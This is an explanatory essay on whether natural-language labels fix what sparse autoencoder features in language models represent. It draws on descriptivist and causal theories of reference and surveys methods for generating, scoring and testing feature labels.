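# Can descriptive labels fix what neural network features represent? Feature labelling and the triviality objection to reference by description

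## What is a feature label, and what would it mean for one to fix content?

A feature label is a short description in ordinary language, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge", that researchers attach to one component of a neural network's internal activity. A network learns from data how to turn inputs into outputs, and nobody decides in advance what each internal part will do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, try to find out afterwards. They split the network's activity into components, look at which inputs make each one active, and write a label that sums up what those inputs have in common. Readers usually take the label as a statement of what the component represents.

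Whether they are right to do so is partly a question about reference, the relation between a sign and what it stands for. Philosophers of language have argued since the late nineteenth century about whether a description can settle what a word refers to, or whether that takes something else, such as the history of the word's use. The same question arises for the parts of a network. A component has determinate content if there is a fact about which of several candidates it represents. For example, the candidates might be the Golden Gate Bridge itself, San Francisco landmarks in general, and the written words "Golden Gate Bridge". A label might make the content determinate, or it might report content that causes or training history had already fixed. There might also be no determinate content to report.

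Some labels matter for safety. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found components in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that they interpreted as representing deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since a model can represent lying without lying itself. But even the weaker claim that a component has something to do with deception depends on the label being right about the component's content.

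### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and it computes the next layer's list from the lists before it. A list of *n* numbers gives the coordinates of a point in a space of *n* dimensions, so researchers can describe activations in terms of directions in that space. An early example comes from Word2vec, a small network from 2013 that assigns a list of numbers to each word. Taking the list for "king", subtracting the list for "man" and adding the list for "woman" gives a point close to the list for "queen" (Grindrod 2026, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*). The same step worked for other pairs, such as "uncle" and "aunt", so one direction in the space corresponded to gender.

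The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases to the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in their activation spaces. In language models, a single neuron, which is one position in the list, rarely matches one concept. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because a network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions. It therefore uses directions that are almost at right angles to one another, and each neuron takes part in many of them. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, activity along one slightly activates others, an effect called interference.

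A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover those directions. Its first layer, the encoder, takes an activation and computes from it a much longer list of numbers, setting every negative result to zero. Its second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activation from the longer list. In symbols, the autoencoder approximates an activation *x* as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

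where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction, and each *f* measures how strongly that direction is active on the present token. Training pushes down the sum of two quantities. One is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the other is a penalty that grows with the total of the *f*'s. The penalty keeps most of the *f*'s at zero, which is what "sparse" means here. Without it, Grindrod explains, the autoencoder could just learn to copy its input. Each unit of the long list, together with its direction, is a feature.

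The largest of the three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet had 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

Training the autoencoder does not give its features names. It rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and each resulting feature is a direction identified by a number. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest autoencoder, and people gave it its English name later, after looking at the texts that activated it. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists two ways of arriving at such an interpretation. Researchers can collect the inputs on which the feature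 is most active, or they can intervene by changing the model's internal state and observing how the output changes. Both kinds of evidence supported the bridge label. The feature was active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on activations from text. When Templeton and colleagues pushed the model's activity far enough along the feature's direction, the model's output was only about the bridge and described the model as the bridge.

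It is less clear that the features an autoencoder finds are the network's own. The researcher chooses how many there will be before training starts, and autoencoders of different sizes can divide the same activity more finely or more coarsely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against treating the result as "the" unique set of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the more guarded word "latents" because researchers still have to establish that these units match the model's features. This worry is real, but it is separate from the worry about content, because even if we were certain that a direction was a working part of the network, we would still have to ask what it represents.

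### One label, three questions

When a researcher writes "31,164,353: the Golden Gate Bridge", the label combines three questions. The first is which internal state the researcher means. The serial number and the autoencoder's weights settle that completely, without any English. The second is what the label's English words mean. That depends on English speakers, and the answer would be the same if nobody had ever built a neural network. The third is what the internal state represents. That depends on the network, and perhaps also on its training and on the world that its training texts describe.

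A clerical error shows that the three are distinct. Suppose someone swaps two rows of a spreadsheet, so that the bridge feature gets the label "brain sciences", which belongs to another feature in the same autoencoder. The serial number still picks out the same direction, "brain sciences" still means brain sciences, and the model runs exactly as before, but the label is wrong. This counts against the idea that labels fix content, because if writing a label were enough to give a feature its content, no label could be wrong.

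The word "feature" adds to the difficulty, because researchers use it both for the thing inside the network and for the thing in the world. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known interpretability papers. In one paper, "features are connected by weights", which puts them inside the network, but elsewhere in the same paper neurons recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are in the world. Philosophers call the internal state that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. From here on, "feature" always refers to a vehicle.

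Finding vehicles and finding contents are separate research projects. An autoencoder is a tool for the first. The second requires some idea of what makes a vehicle have the content it has, which philosophers call a theory of content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a state represent cats, rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The candidates they list for neural networks include the vehicle's relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles, but not labels. Their question is metasemantic because it concerns the facts that make something mean what it does. "It represents cats" answers only the semantic question of what the state means.

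### Reference by description and reference by causes

Descriptivism, which Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell developed for proper names, is the oldest detailed account of how a sign gets its reference. It holds that a name refers to whatever satisfies the description its user associates with it. If someone associates "Napoleon" with "the emperor of the French who was defeated at Waterloo", the name refers to whoever that was. This explains how people can talk about the dead and the distant, whom they cannot point to. It also explains why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was news to astronomers. Both names refer to Venus, but one was associated with a description of a body in the evening sky and the other with a description of a body in the morning sky. John Searle defended a later version, in which a name refers to whatever satisfies enough of a cluster of descriptions. Descriptivism extends easily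 to words for kinds of stuff, so "water" might refer to whatever is the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and lakes. It is an appealing account of feature labels because a label is already a description.

In the 1970 lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke pointed out that a description can either give a term's meaning, as a synonym does, or merely fix its reference. His example is the metre. Suppose someone stipulates that one metre is to be the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain time. The stipulator uses the stick to single out a length, and "one metre" then stands for that length even when we talk about situations where the stick is longer or shorter. If the stick had been hot at that time, for instance, it would have been longer than one metre. So the description fixes the reference of "one metre" without giving its meaning. Kripke calls a term that keeps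 its referent in this way a "rigid designator". Most descriptions are not rigid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* gives the example of "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky", which actually picks out Venus but might have picked out Mars if cosmic dust had obscured Venus.

For labels, only the weaker job matters, which is to settle what a feature represents without necessarily being synonymous with it. Kripke observes that the person who fixes the metre by the stick knows, without measuring, that the stick is one metre long at that time. If a label fixed a feature's content in the same way, the researcher who wrote it would know without any experiment that it was correct. But researchers test and score labels, and reject some of them. The person who defines the metre also has authority over the word "metre" because it is their own word, whereas a researcher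 has no such authority over a direction in a model's activations. So if descriptions fix what features represent, they must do so by some means other than a researcher's stipulation.

Kripke's best-known case against descriptivism targets even the weaker version. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man named Schmidt actually did the work, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. If "Gödel" refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with the name, these people have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thinks it obvious that they have instead been talking about Gödel and believing something false about him. There are real cases too. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms, which Kripke had heard were Richard Dedekind's, yet "Peano"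 does not refer to Dedekind. Speakers also often refer to someone without having a description that singles that person out. Someone who can say only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" still refers to Feynman.

The obvious reply for descriptivists is to pick a better description. Perhaps speakers associate "Gödel" with "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". Kripke answers that this is circular if everyone does it, because people can attribute the proof to Gödel only if they can already refer to him. Searle's version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference*, gives weight to contents such as "the individual whom others in my community call 'Einstein'". That is harder to dismiss, since it relies on other people's reference instead of trying to replace it. It also comes close to building the rival theory into the description.

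That rival is the causal theory of reference. In Kripke's rough statement, a name begins with an initial "baptism", in which someone points at a thing or describes it and gives it a name. Others pick the name up and pass it on, each intending to refer to whatever the previous user referred to. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark breaks the chain. The name's reference depends on the actual chain leading back to the thing, and speakers need not remember that chain or be able to identify the thing. Kripke presented this as a better picture, not as a finished theory, and critics soon found gaps. Gareth Evans noted that "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland. It came to refer to the island because Marco Polo misunderstood it, although he had apparently meant to use the name as others did. Michael Devitt answered that later encounters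 with the island can ground the name afresh. But Devitt also conceded that description plays some role. Because pointing alone does not settle what one is pointing at, someone naming a dog must at least think of it as an animal and not as, say, a spot in the visual field.

Hilary Putnam extended the causal account to words for natural kinds. In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), he argues that "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples that speakers actually call "water". Scientists have to discover what makes something the same liquid, and speakers can use the word correctly for centuries before anyone knows. Speakers can also rely on experts to tell real samples from false ones, as most people do with gold.

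All these theories concern words, whose users have beliefs and intentions, but a feature has no such user. Researchers associate a description with a feature only after training, and the model does not use their descriptions. The causal theory does not directly apply either, because no one holds a baptism for a feature and no speaker passes it on. Both accounts need some adjustment before they apply to a network, and a fixed example helps to test them.

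### Feature W

Suppose researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations. One feature, W, is active on passages about rivers, taps, rain and thirst. A researcher reads the passages and labels W "water".

In the first test case, three labels fit W's activity almost equally well: "water", "clear drinkable liquid" and "the word 'water' and its synonyms". These labels describe different things. Seawater is water but isn't drinkable, and gin is a clear, drinkable liquid but isn't water. The third label describes words rather than liquids. A writer can describe a swim in a lake without using any word for water, or use the word "water" in a crossword clue that isn't about a liquid. In ordinary writing, though, the three usually occur together, so passages that would separate them are rare, and W's activity on those passages is mixed. Is there a fact about which of the three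 W represents, and if so, what makes it a fact? This puzzle is closely related to what theorists of content call the disjunction problem, which arises when several different things reliably set off the same state.

The second case comes from Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is XYZ instead of H₂O, where "XYZ" abbreviates a long chemical formula. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and in normal conditions nobody can tell the two apart without chemistry. English speakers on Twin Earth call it "water". In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew what the liquid was made of, a speaker on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth could have been exact duplicates in everything they thought and felt. Yet in Putnam's view the Earth speaker's word "water" applied to H₂O and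 the counterpart's to XYZ, so what is in a speaker's head does not determine what the word applies to.

We can construct a similar case with a network in place of the speaker. Suppose the writers of Twin Earth produced, letter for letter, the same texts as the writers of Earth, all before the rise of chemistry. Engineers on each planet train a network of the same design on their own planet's texts, with the same initial weights and the same order of training data. The two networks end up with identical weights, and so do the autoencoders trained on them. Twin Earth's network therefore has its own W, which is active on the same strings and has the same effects on the output. But Earth's writers drank H₂O, while Twin Earth's drank XYZ. Does W represent H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, or the same thing on both?

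The label itself doesn't help, because its meaning differs in the same way. A researcher on Earth who labels W "water" is using a word for H₂O, while a researcher on Twin Earth who writes the same label is using a word for XYZ. If the Earth researcher flew to Twin Earth and labelled the network there, the label would still mean H₂O, and whether it was true of that network's W would be a separate question. Some philosophers would say that "water" has two kinds of content, one that the two planets share and one that they don't, and the distinction between primary and secondary intensions is one way to make this precise.

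Further evidence, such as passages about gin and crosswords, might help with the first case, but no test on the networks could help with the second, because every test gives the same result on both networks. If W differs in content between the planets, the difference has to come from outside the networks. A simple descriptivist who takes the content from "clear drinkable liquid" will find no difference, because both substances fit the description. A simple causal theorist will find one, because the causes were different, but will have trouble with the first case. There, the liquid, its look and taste, and the word itself all helped to cause the texts on which W is active. Any theory of what fixes content, whether it appeals to descriptions, causes, training history or the structure of the whole network, has to account for both cases.

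## How are features labelled, and what does a label's score measure?

Labelling the roughly 34 million features in the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet would take one person more than sixty years without a break, at a minute per feature. Researchers therefore have language models write and grade the labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 label neurons rather than autoencoder features, covering every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model.

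Bills et al. (2023) ran text through GPT-2 and recorded how active each neuron was on each token. They then showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron was active, along with the recorded values, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to. To grade the description, they gave it back to GPT-4 without the values and asked it to predict the neuron's activity on each token of a passage. The label's score measures how closely the predictions matched the real activity.

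In an announcement that AI Singapore reposted in 2024, the OpenAI team wrote that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4's labels were worse than human ones. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised the label based on the neuron's responses to them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard, on which a label is right only if the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to the labelled concept. By that standard, even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates. The poor results were partly due to most neurons responding to several unrelated things, a problem that sparse autoencoders were meant to solve.

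### The pipeline for autoencoder features

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source version of the method for autoencoder features, which they present in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The forum post *Automating interpretability with agents* describes their software, Delphi, as the current standard for labelling these features.

The pipeline starts with a large sample of text. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens through the model, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature was active. A feature that is never active in the sample gets no label, but it may be active on different text. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of a layer's features were never active on a sample of web text, compared with only 1% on the Pile, a collection closer to the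 autoencoder's training data.

For each remaining feature, the software picks 40 short excerpts in which the feature is active. It marks the active tokens, lists their activation strengths, and passes the excerpts to a language model called the explainer, which writes the label. Its instructions are to keep the label short and not to list alternatives. With Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer, this costs about $200 per million features.

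The label depends heavily on which 40 excerpts the explainer sees. For one feature, the excerpts with the strongest activity led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the whole range of activity led to a broader label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and this label predicted the feature's activity much better. For another feature, the wider sample gave the worse label, a vague one about prepositions and articles that did little better than chance, although the strongest excerpts were plainly about food and leftovers. On average, Paulo and colleagues got higher scores by sampling from the whole range.

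Other researchers have changed how the explainer works. In Han, Xu and colleagues' *SAGE* (2025) and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a language model proposes several labels for a feature and tests them on texts designed for the purpose, instead of stopping after one label.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

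The grading method of Bills and colleagues is called simulation scoring. If *aₜ* is the feature's real activity on token *t* and *sₜ* is the activity that the scoring model predicts from the label, the score is the Pearson correlation between the two:

r = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √[Σ(sₜ − s̄)² · Σ(aₜ − ā)²]

where s̄ and ā are the averages over all the tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activity, and a score of 0 means that there is no linear relation between them. Because the model has to make a prediction for every token, simulation is expensive. It also usually relies on a small set of texts in which strongly activating ones are heavily over-represented.

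Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should mainly work as a yes-or-no classifier, since a feature is inactive on almost all text. In detection scoring, the scorer sees the label and some passages, and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks are on the right tokens. One of their sample prompts uses a label about positions in American football. A passage about football coaches with marks around "about" and "men" should fail the fuzzing test, because those words don't name positions, even though the topic is close.

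Both tests produce four counts. True positives (TP) are active cases that the scorer calls active, and false negatives (FN) are active cases that it misses. False positives (FP) are inactive cases that it calls active, and true negatives (TN) are inactive cases that it rejects. Four standard measures follow:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
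- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

Suppose a scorer tests the label "water" for feature W on 100 passages where W is active and 100 where it isn't. The scorer picks out 90 passages, and W is active in 80 of them. Precision is 80/90 (0.89), recall is 80/100 (0.80), and F1 is 0.84. Accuracy, the measure Paulo and colleagues report for detection and fuzzing, is 170/200 (0.85). A label that is too broad, such as "liquids", tends to have high recall and low precision, while one that is too narrow, such as "rain", tends to have low recall and high precision.

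These numbers depend on the even split between active and inactive passages, but active passages are much rarer in ordinary text. Most of the features that Paulo and colleagues studied were active in less than 0.1% of their data. If W is active in one passage in a thousand, then a million ordinary passages include 1,000 active ones, and at the same error rates the scorer finds 800 of them. It also wrongly picks out 99,900 of the other 999,000, so precision falls from 0.89 to under 0.01. A label can therefore have an accuracy of 0.85 on a balanced test and still be wrong about nearly every ordinary passage it picks out.

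### How well do labels score?

Paulo and colleagues usually tested each label on 100 active and 100 inactive passages, taking ten active passages from each tenth of the feature's range of activity. In their main comparison, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Labels assigned at random scored 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The typical label is therefore informative, but it falls well short of describing all and only the passages that activate the feature.

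The scores don't always agree, because the scoring methods test different things. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing but only 0.44 for detection. One label described verbs that connect a subject to further details, typically in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer could recognise the right verbs when they were marked, but 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because almost any passage contains such a verb. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which part of the address made the feature active. When people rated how well labels fitted particular passages, their ratings correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

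Random inactive passages also make the tests too easy. A passage about tax law can't show whether W responds to water or to all liquids, since both labels correctly predict that W will be inactive. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, therefore search for inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones. For W, these might be sentences about milk or petrol. They report that such sentences are more effective at falsifying labels, and that existing methods tend to produce overly broad labels and to overlook features with several unrelated triggers. Their own labels can list several triggers as separate components, and their explainer refines candidate labels along the branches of a tree. Both changes improved label quality. Several different labels may still pass the tests with nearly equal scores.

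Another way to catch broad labels is to generate new texts from the label and measure whether the feature is active on them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public website of features and labels. One feature had a label about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label didn't activate it at all. Another was labelled "third-person singular verbs", although its trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is such a verb, but the label is far too general.

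A label can score low because the feature is hard to interpret, even if the label is good. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that the usual tests don't separate the quality of the label from the interpretability of the feature. If a feature responds to many unrelated things, even the best short label will score badly. *Automating interpretability with agents* gives weak evidence of such a limit. Delphi's labels scored 84% and those of a more elaborate agent scored 82%. Human experts, who could try their own prompts and steer the model with the feature, scored only 58%.

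We can't infer from a label's high score that the labelled unit is one of the network's own representations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which either the directions or the activity patterns were random, or in which the directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Paulo and colleagues had found that an autoencoder with no training scored only about 0.55, so the tests do measure something. But a unit can apparently get a good label without having a direction that training discovered in the network.

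A label also doesn't have to be in ordinary English to score well. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) write labels in a structured language of patterns, because English labels are often vague and inconsistent. Their labels match the accuracy of English ones. A label is scored as a rule for sorting texts, so any rule that sorts them equally well gets the same score.

### Labels from a feature's effects

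All the tests so far concern what makes a feature active, but a feature also affects what the model writes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is mainly active on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplify it, the model produces words about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest something like the "war" in "trade war" or "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

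Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare three sources of labels. The usual one, which they call MaxAct, is the set of inputs that activate the feature most. In TokenChange, they hold the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random snippets of text, and find the tokens whose scores as the next word change most. VocabProj needs no text. It multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

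w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here *v* is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, W_U is the matrix, and *w* is the resulting list of scores. In both output-based methods, an explainer reads the tokens with the most extreme values and writes a label.

They then tested every label in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's average activity is higher on the first five, which is a lenient standard. In the output test, the researchers separately amplify the feature and each of two random features while the model being studied continues openings such as "I think". A judge model reads the three sets of continuations and tries to pick the set that fits the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

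Input-based labels did better on the input test and output-based labels did better on the output test, often by a wide margin, with the largest gaps at 15 to 30 percentage points. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the input-based MaxAct labels passed the input test about 86% of the time, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange, which are both output-based. Combining the sources usually gave the best results on both tests.

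Paulo and colleagues found a similar split. Their intervention score measures how much more probable a label becomes, in the judgement of a scoring model, after it reads text that the subject model wrote with the feature amplified:

S = average of log p(label | text with the intervention) − average of log p(label | ordinary text)

Intervention scores are compared at equal intervention strength, because a strong enough intervention can make any model repeat a few words, which are easy to describe. These scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One feature made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6. A pipeline that filters out labels with low detection scores would probably have discarded this feature.

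There is also a mathematical reason why observing a feature's activity can't in general settle its effects. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write F(x) for the model's output given an activation *x*. Ordinary texts produce activations that vary along some directions and not others. Let *ζ* be a direction at right angles to all of that variation, let *x₁* be one of the observed activations, and define a second function

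G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

For every activation that the texts produce, *x* − *x₁* has no component along *ζ*, so the added term is zero and F and G give the same output. But if an intervention moves the activation by *u*, the changes in the two outputs differ by *ζ* · *u*. If *u* lies at least partly outside the observed variation, we can choose *ζ* to make this difference as large as we like, in either direction. Statistics of the observed activations and outputs then can't even determine whether the intervention will raise or lower the output.

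Researchers who have the model's weights can avoid this problem by calculating how sensitive the output is to each direction. When Guo and colleagues switched off single features, these sensitivities correctly predicted the sign of the change in 91–97% of cases that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for a regression on observed activity. The regression used only activity on the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens. The experiments tested statistical scores rather than English labels, but a label written from activating texts is also based on observed activity.

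### Labels from a feature's weights

Because the weights determine what the network computes, some researchers try to read a feature's role directly from them. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat a feature as two lists of numbers. The encoder weights determine when the feature becomes active, and the decoder direction is what it then adds to the model's activations. They compare the encoder weights with the list of numbers the model assigns to each input token to find the tokens that should activate the feature, and apply VocabProj's calculation to the decoder direction to find the tokens it should promote.

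Liu and Deng then ask whether the ten highest-scoring tokens belong together. A feature passes if those tokens have similar spellings, the model represents them as similar, and the feature's influence falls mostly on a few tokens. One passing feature had "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest" near the top of its list. On the output side, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed. The share ranged from about 50% down to 10% across the thresholds they tried. Failing the test doesn't show that a feature is meaningless, since a feature for irony, say, might not favour any particular group of words.

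Interventions confirmed that the passing features affect the tokens on their lists. Liu and Deng switched off a passing feature and, separately, a failing feature of similar size that was active at the same point in the text. The passing feature had the larger effect on its top token in 88–100% of pairs.

A feature can have a coherent list of input tokens without a coherent list of output tokens, or the reverse. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many features had coherent input lists but almost none had coherent output lists. In the last layer, over half had coherent output lists, while coherent input lists had almost disappeared. Other features affect attention, the mechanism that moves information between token positions. Liu and Deng calculated that about 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B could direct nearly all the attention of at least one attention unit in the next layer to ten or fewer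 other features. "Makes the model attend to the subject of the sentence" might be a better label for such a feature than any list of topics.

A label can also come from a feature's decoder direction alone. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert this direction into a language model and train the model's later layers to describe it in English. Once trained, the system can label new features without texts that activate them.

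The token that most strongly activates a feature is often not the one that its output weights promote most. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in GPT-2 Small in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They separated out the features that respond almost entirely to one word, which made up only 364 of 294,912. The two tokens matched for 89% of these one-word features, but for only 12% of the others. Labels on Neuronpedia contained the most activating token for 64% of the one-word features and 8% of the others.

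These figures show that inputs and outputs generally agree only for the simplest features, but they don't mean that 88% or 92% of ordinary labels are wrong. A feature that is active on "New" and promotes "York" counts as a mismatch, although nothing is wrong with it, and a good label for a feature about cold things need not contain the word "freezer".

### From scores to content

Suppose researchers apply all these tests to W and the label "water". Simulation, detection, fuzzing and newly generated texts test the label's relation to W's inputs by checking whether "water" predicts which texts activate W. Steering and intervention scores test its relation to outputs by checking whether the model writes about water when researchers amplify W. Comparisons with the encoder and decoder test its relation to the weights. Natural language autoencoders add a test of whether a second model can rebuild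 an activation from its description.

None of these tests measures what W represents, as cases of mistaken representation show. Suppose a kitchen has a smoke alarm, and the only thing that ever burns there is toast. "Burnt toast" predicts when the alarm sounds far better than "house fire" does, and would score higher on detection, precision and recall. Yet it is natural to say that the alarm signals a fire and that the toast sets off false alarms. A detection score can't register a false alarm of this kind, because it counts every mismatch between label and activity as an error in the label rather than in the thing labelled. If W represents water but is sometimes active on passages about gin, a label that includes gin will score higher.

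Gur-Arieh and colleagues state that a feature's causal role, meaning what activates it and what it does to the output, determines which concept it represents. If they are right, the input and output tests together are good evidence of what a feature represents. But high scores can't confirm this theory of representation, because a label could predict the kitchen alarm's whole causal role and still leave open whether the alarm represents fire, smoke or toast.

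## Can the evidence choose between rival labels for one feature?

Suppose researchers want to choose between two of W's labels, "water" and "clear drinkable liquid". They take 1,000 passages, of which W is active on 200, and decide for each passage whether each label is true of it. The scores come out very close:

| Label | Passages it is true of | W active on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
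| Water | 210 | 190 | 0.905 | 0.95 | 0.927 |
| Clear drinkable liquid | 220 | 194 | 0.882 | 0.97 | 0.924 |

"Water" scores slightly higher on F1, which weights precision and recall equally, but "clear drinkable liquid" scores higher on F2, which gives recall more weight (0.951 to 0.941). Nothing about W determines which measure the researchers should use.

The comparison also rests on far fewer than 1,000 passages, because most passages fit both labels or neither. Suppose the labels disagree about only 30. Ten are about water that isn't clear and drinkable, and W is active on four of them. The other 20 are about clear, drinkable liquids other than water, and W is active on eight. "Water" is then right about 16 of the 30 and "clear drinkable liquid" about 14. Thirty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 86% of the time, so the data give almost no reason to prefer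 either label.

The researchers could write more passages on which the labels disagree. Suppose they write 100 about muddy rivers, which only "water" fits, and 100 about gin, which only "clear drinkable liquid" fits. W is active on 60 of the river passages and 35 of the gin passages, so "water" is right about 125 of the 200 and "clear drinkable liquid" about 75. This is evidence for "water" over its rival, but "water" is still wrong about 75 passages. Perhaps most of the gin passages that activate W mention ice, in which case "water, or a drink with ice" would score higher. The researchers could keep adding clauses like this until the label listed every passage on which W is active, which would give it a perfect score without explaining anything.

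A label can also score well by naming something that merely tends to accompany what the feature responds to. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that a predictive test can't distinguish such a label from one that captures what the feature does, and that such a label may fail when the data change. The best way to use texts is therefore to change the data on purpose, as the gin passages do.

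But no set of texts can distinguish between labels that are true of exactly the same texts. Precision, recall and F1 depend only on which passages a label is true of and which passages W is active on, so two such labels get equal scores however many passages the researchers add. "Water" and "H₂O" are an example, since any passage about water is about H₂O and vice versa. A scoring model might still give them different scores, perhaps because it associates "H₂O" with chemistry textbooks, but the difference would only show how the model interprets the wording.

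The same difficulty can arise before anyone writes a label. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, if two of the network's features always occur together in an autoencoder's training data, learning to reconstruct the data can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. The autoencoder might then use one unit to represent both features.

### Replacing Texas with California

Interventions put a feature into situations that ordinary texts may never produce. In a well-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might reach the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or have memorised it from a similar sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) looked for the intermediate step.

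A language model alternates between attention layers and layers of neurons that process each token position separately. The researchers built a substitute model that keeps the original attention but replaces the neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, using a network called a cross-layer transcoder. They labelled features by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped features with related meanings. They then drew a graph of which groups contributed to which on this prompt. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also promoted "Austin" more directly.

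The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model after they had settled the labels and groups. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the group for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

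The researchers then ran the same analysis with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features in the corresponding position. They returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" group and activated the "California" group. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still said "Dallas". Other swaps also worked, but those where the inserted features didn't stand for a US state needed a stronger intervention.

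This is better evidence for the label "Texas" than any detection score. If the features stood for, say, cattle ranching, we would have no reason to expect that swapping them for "California" features would change one capital to another. Researchers could run a similar experiment on W by giving the model a sentence about the chemical formula of the liquid in a jug and replacing W with a feature for gin. If W represents water, we would expect the answer to change from H₂O to the formula for alcohol. To test the label "the word 'water'", researchers could amplify W while the model writes in French and see whether it writes "eau" or the English word.

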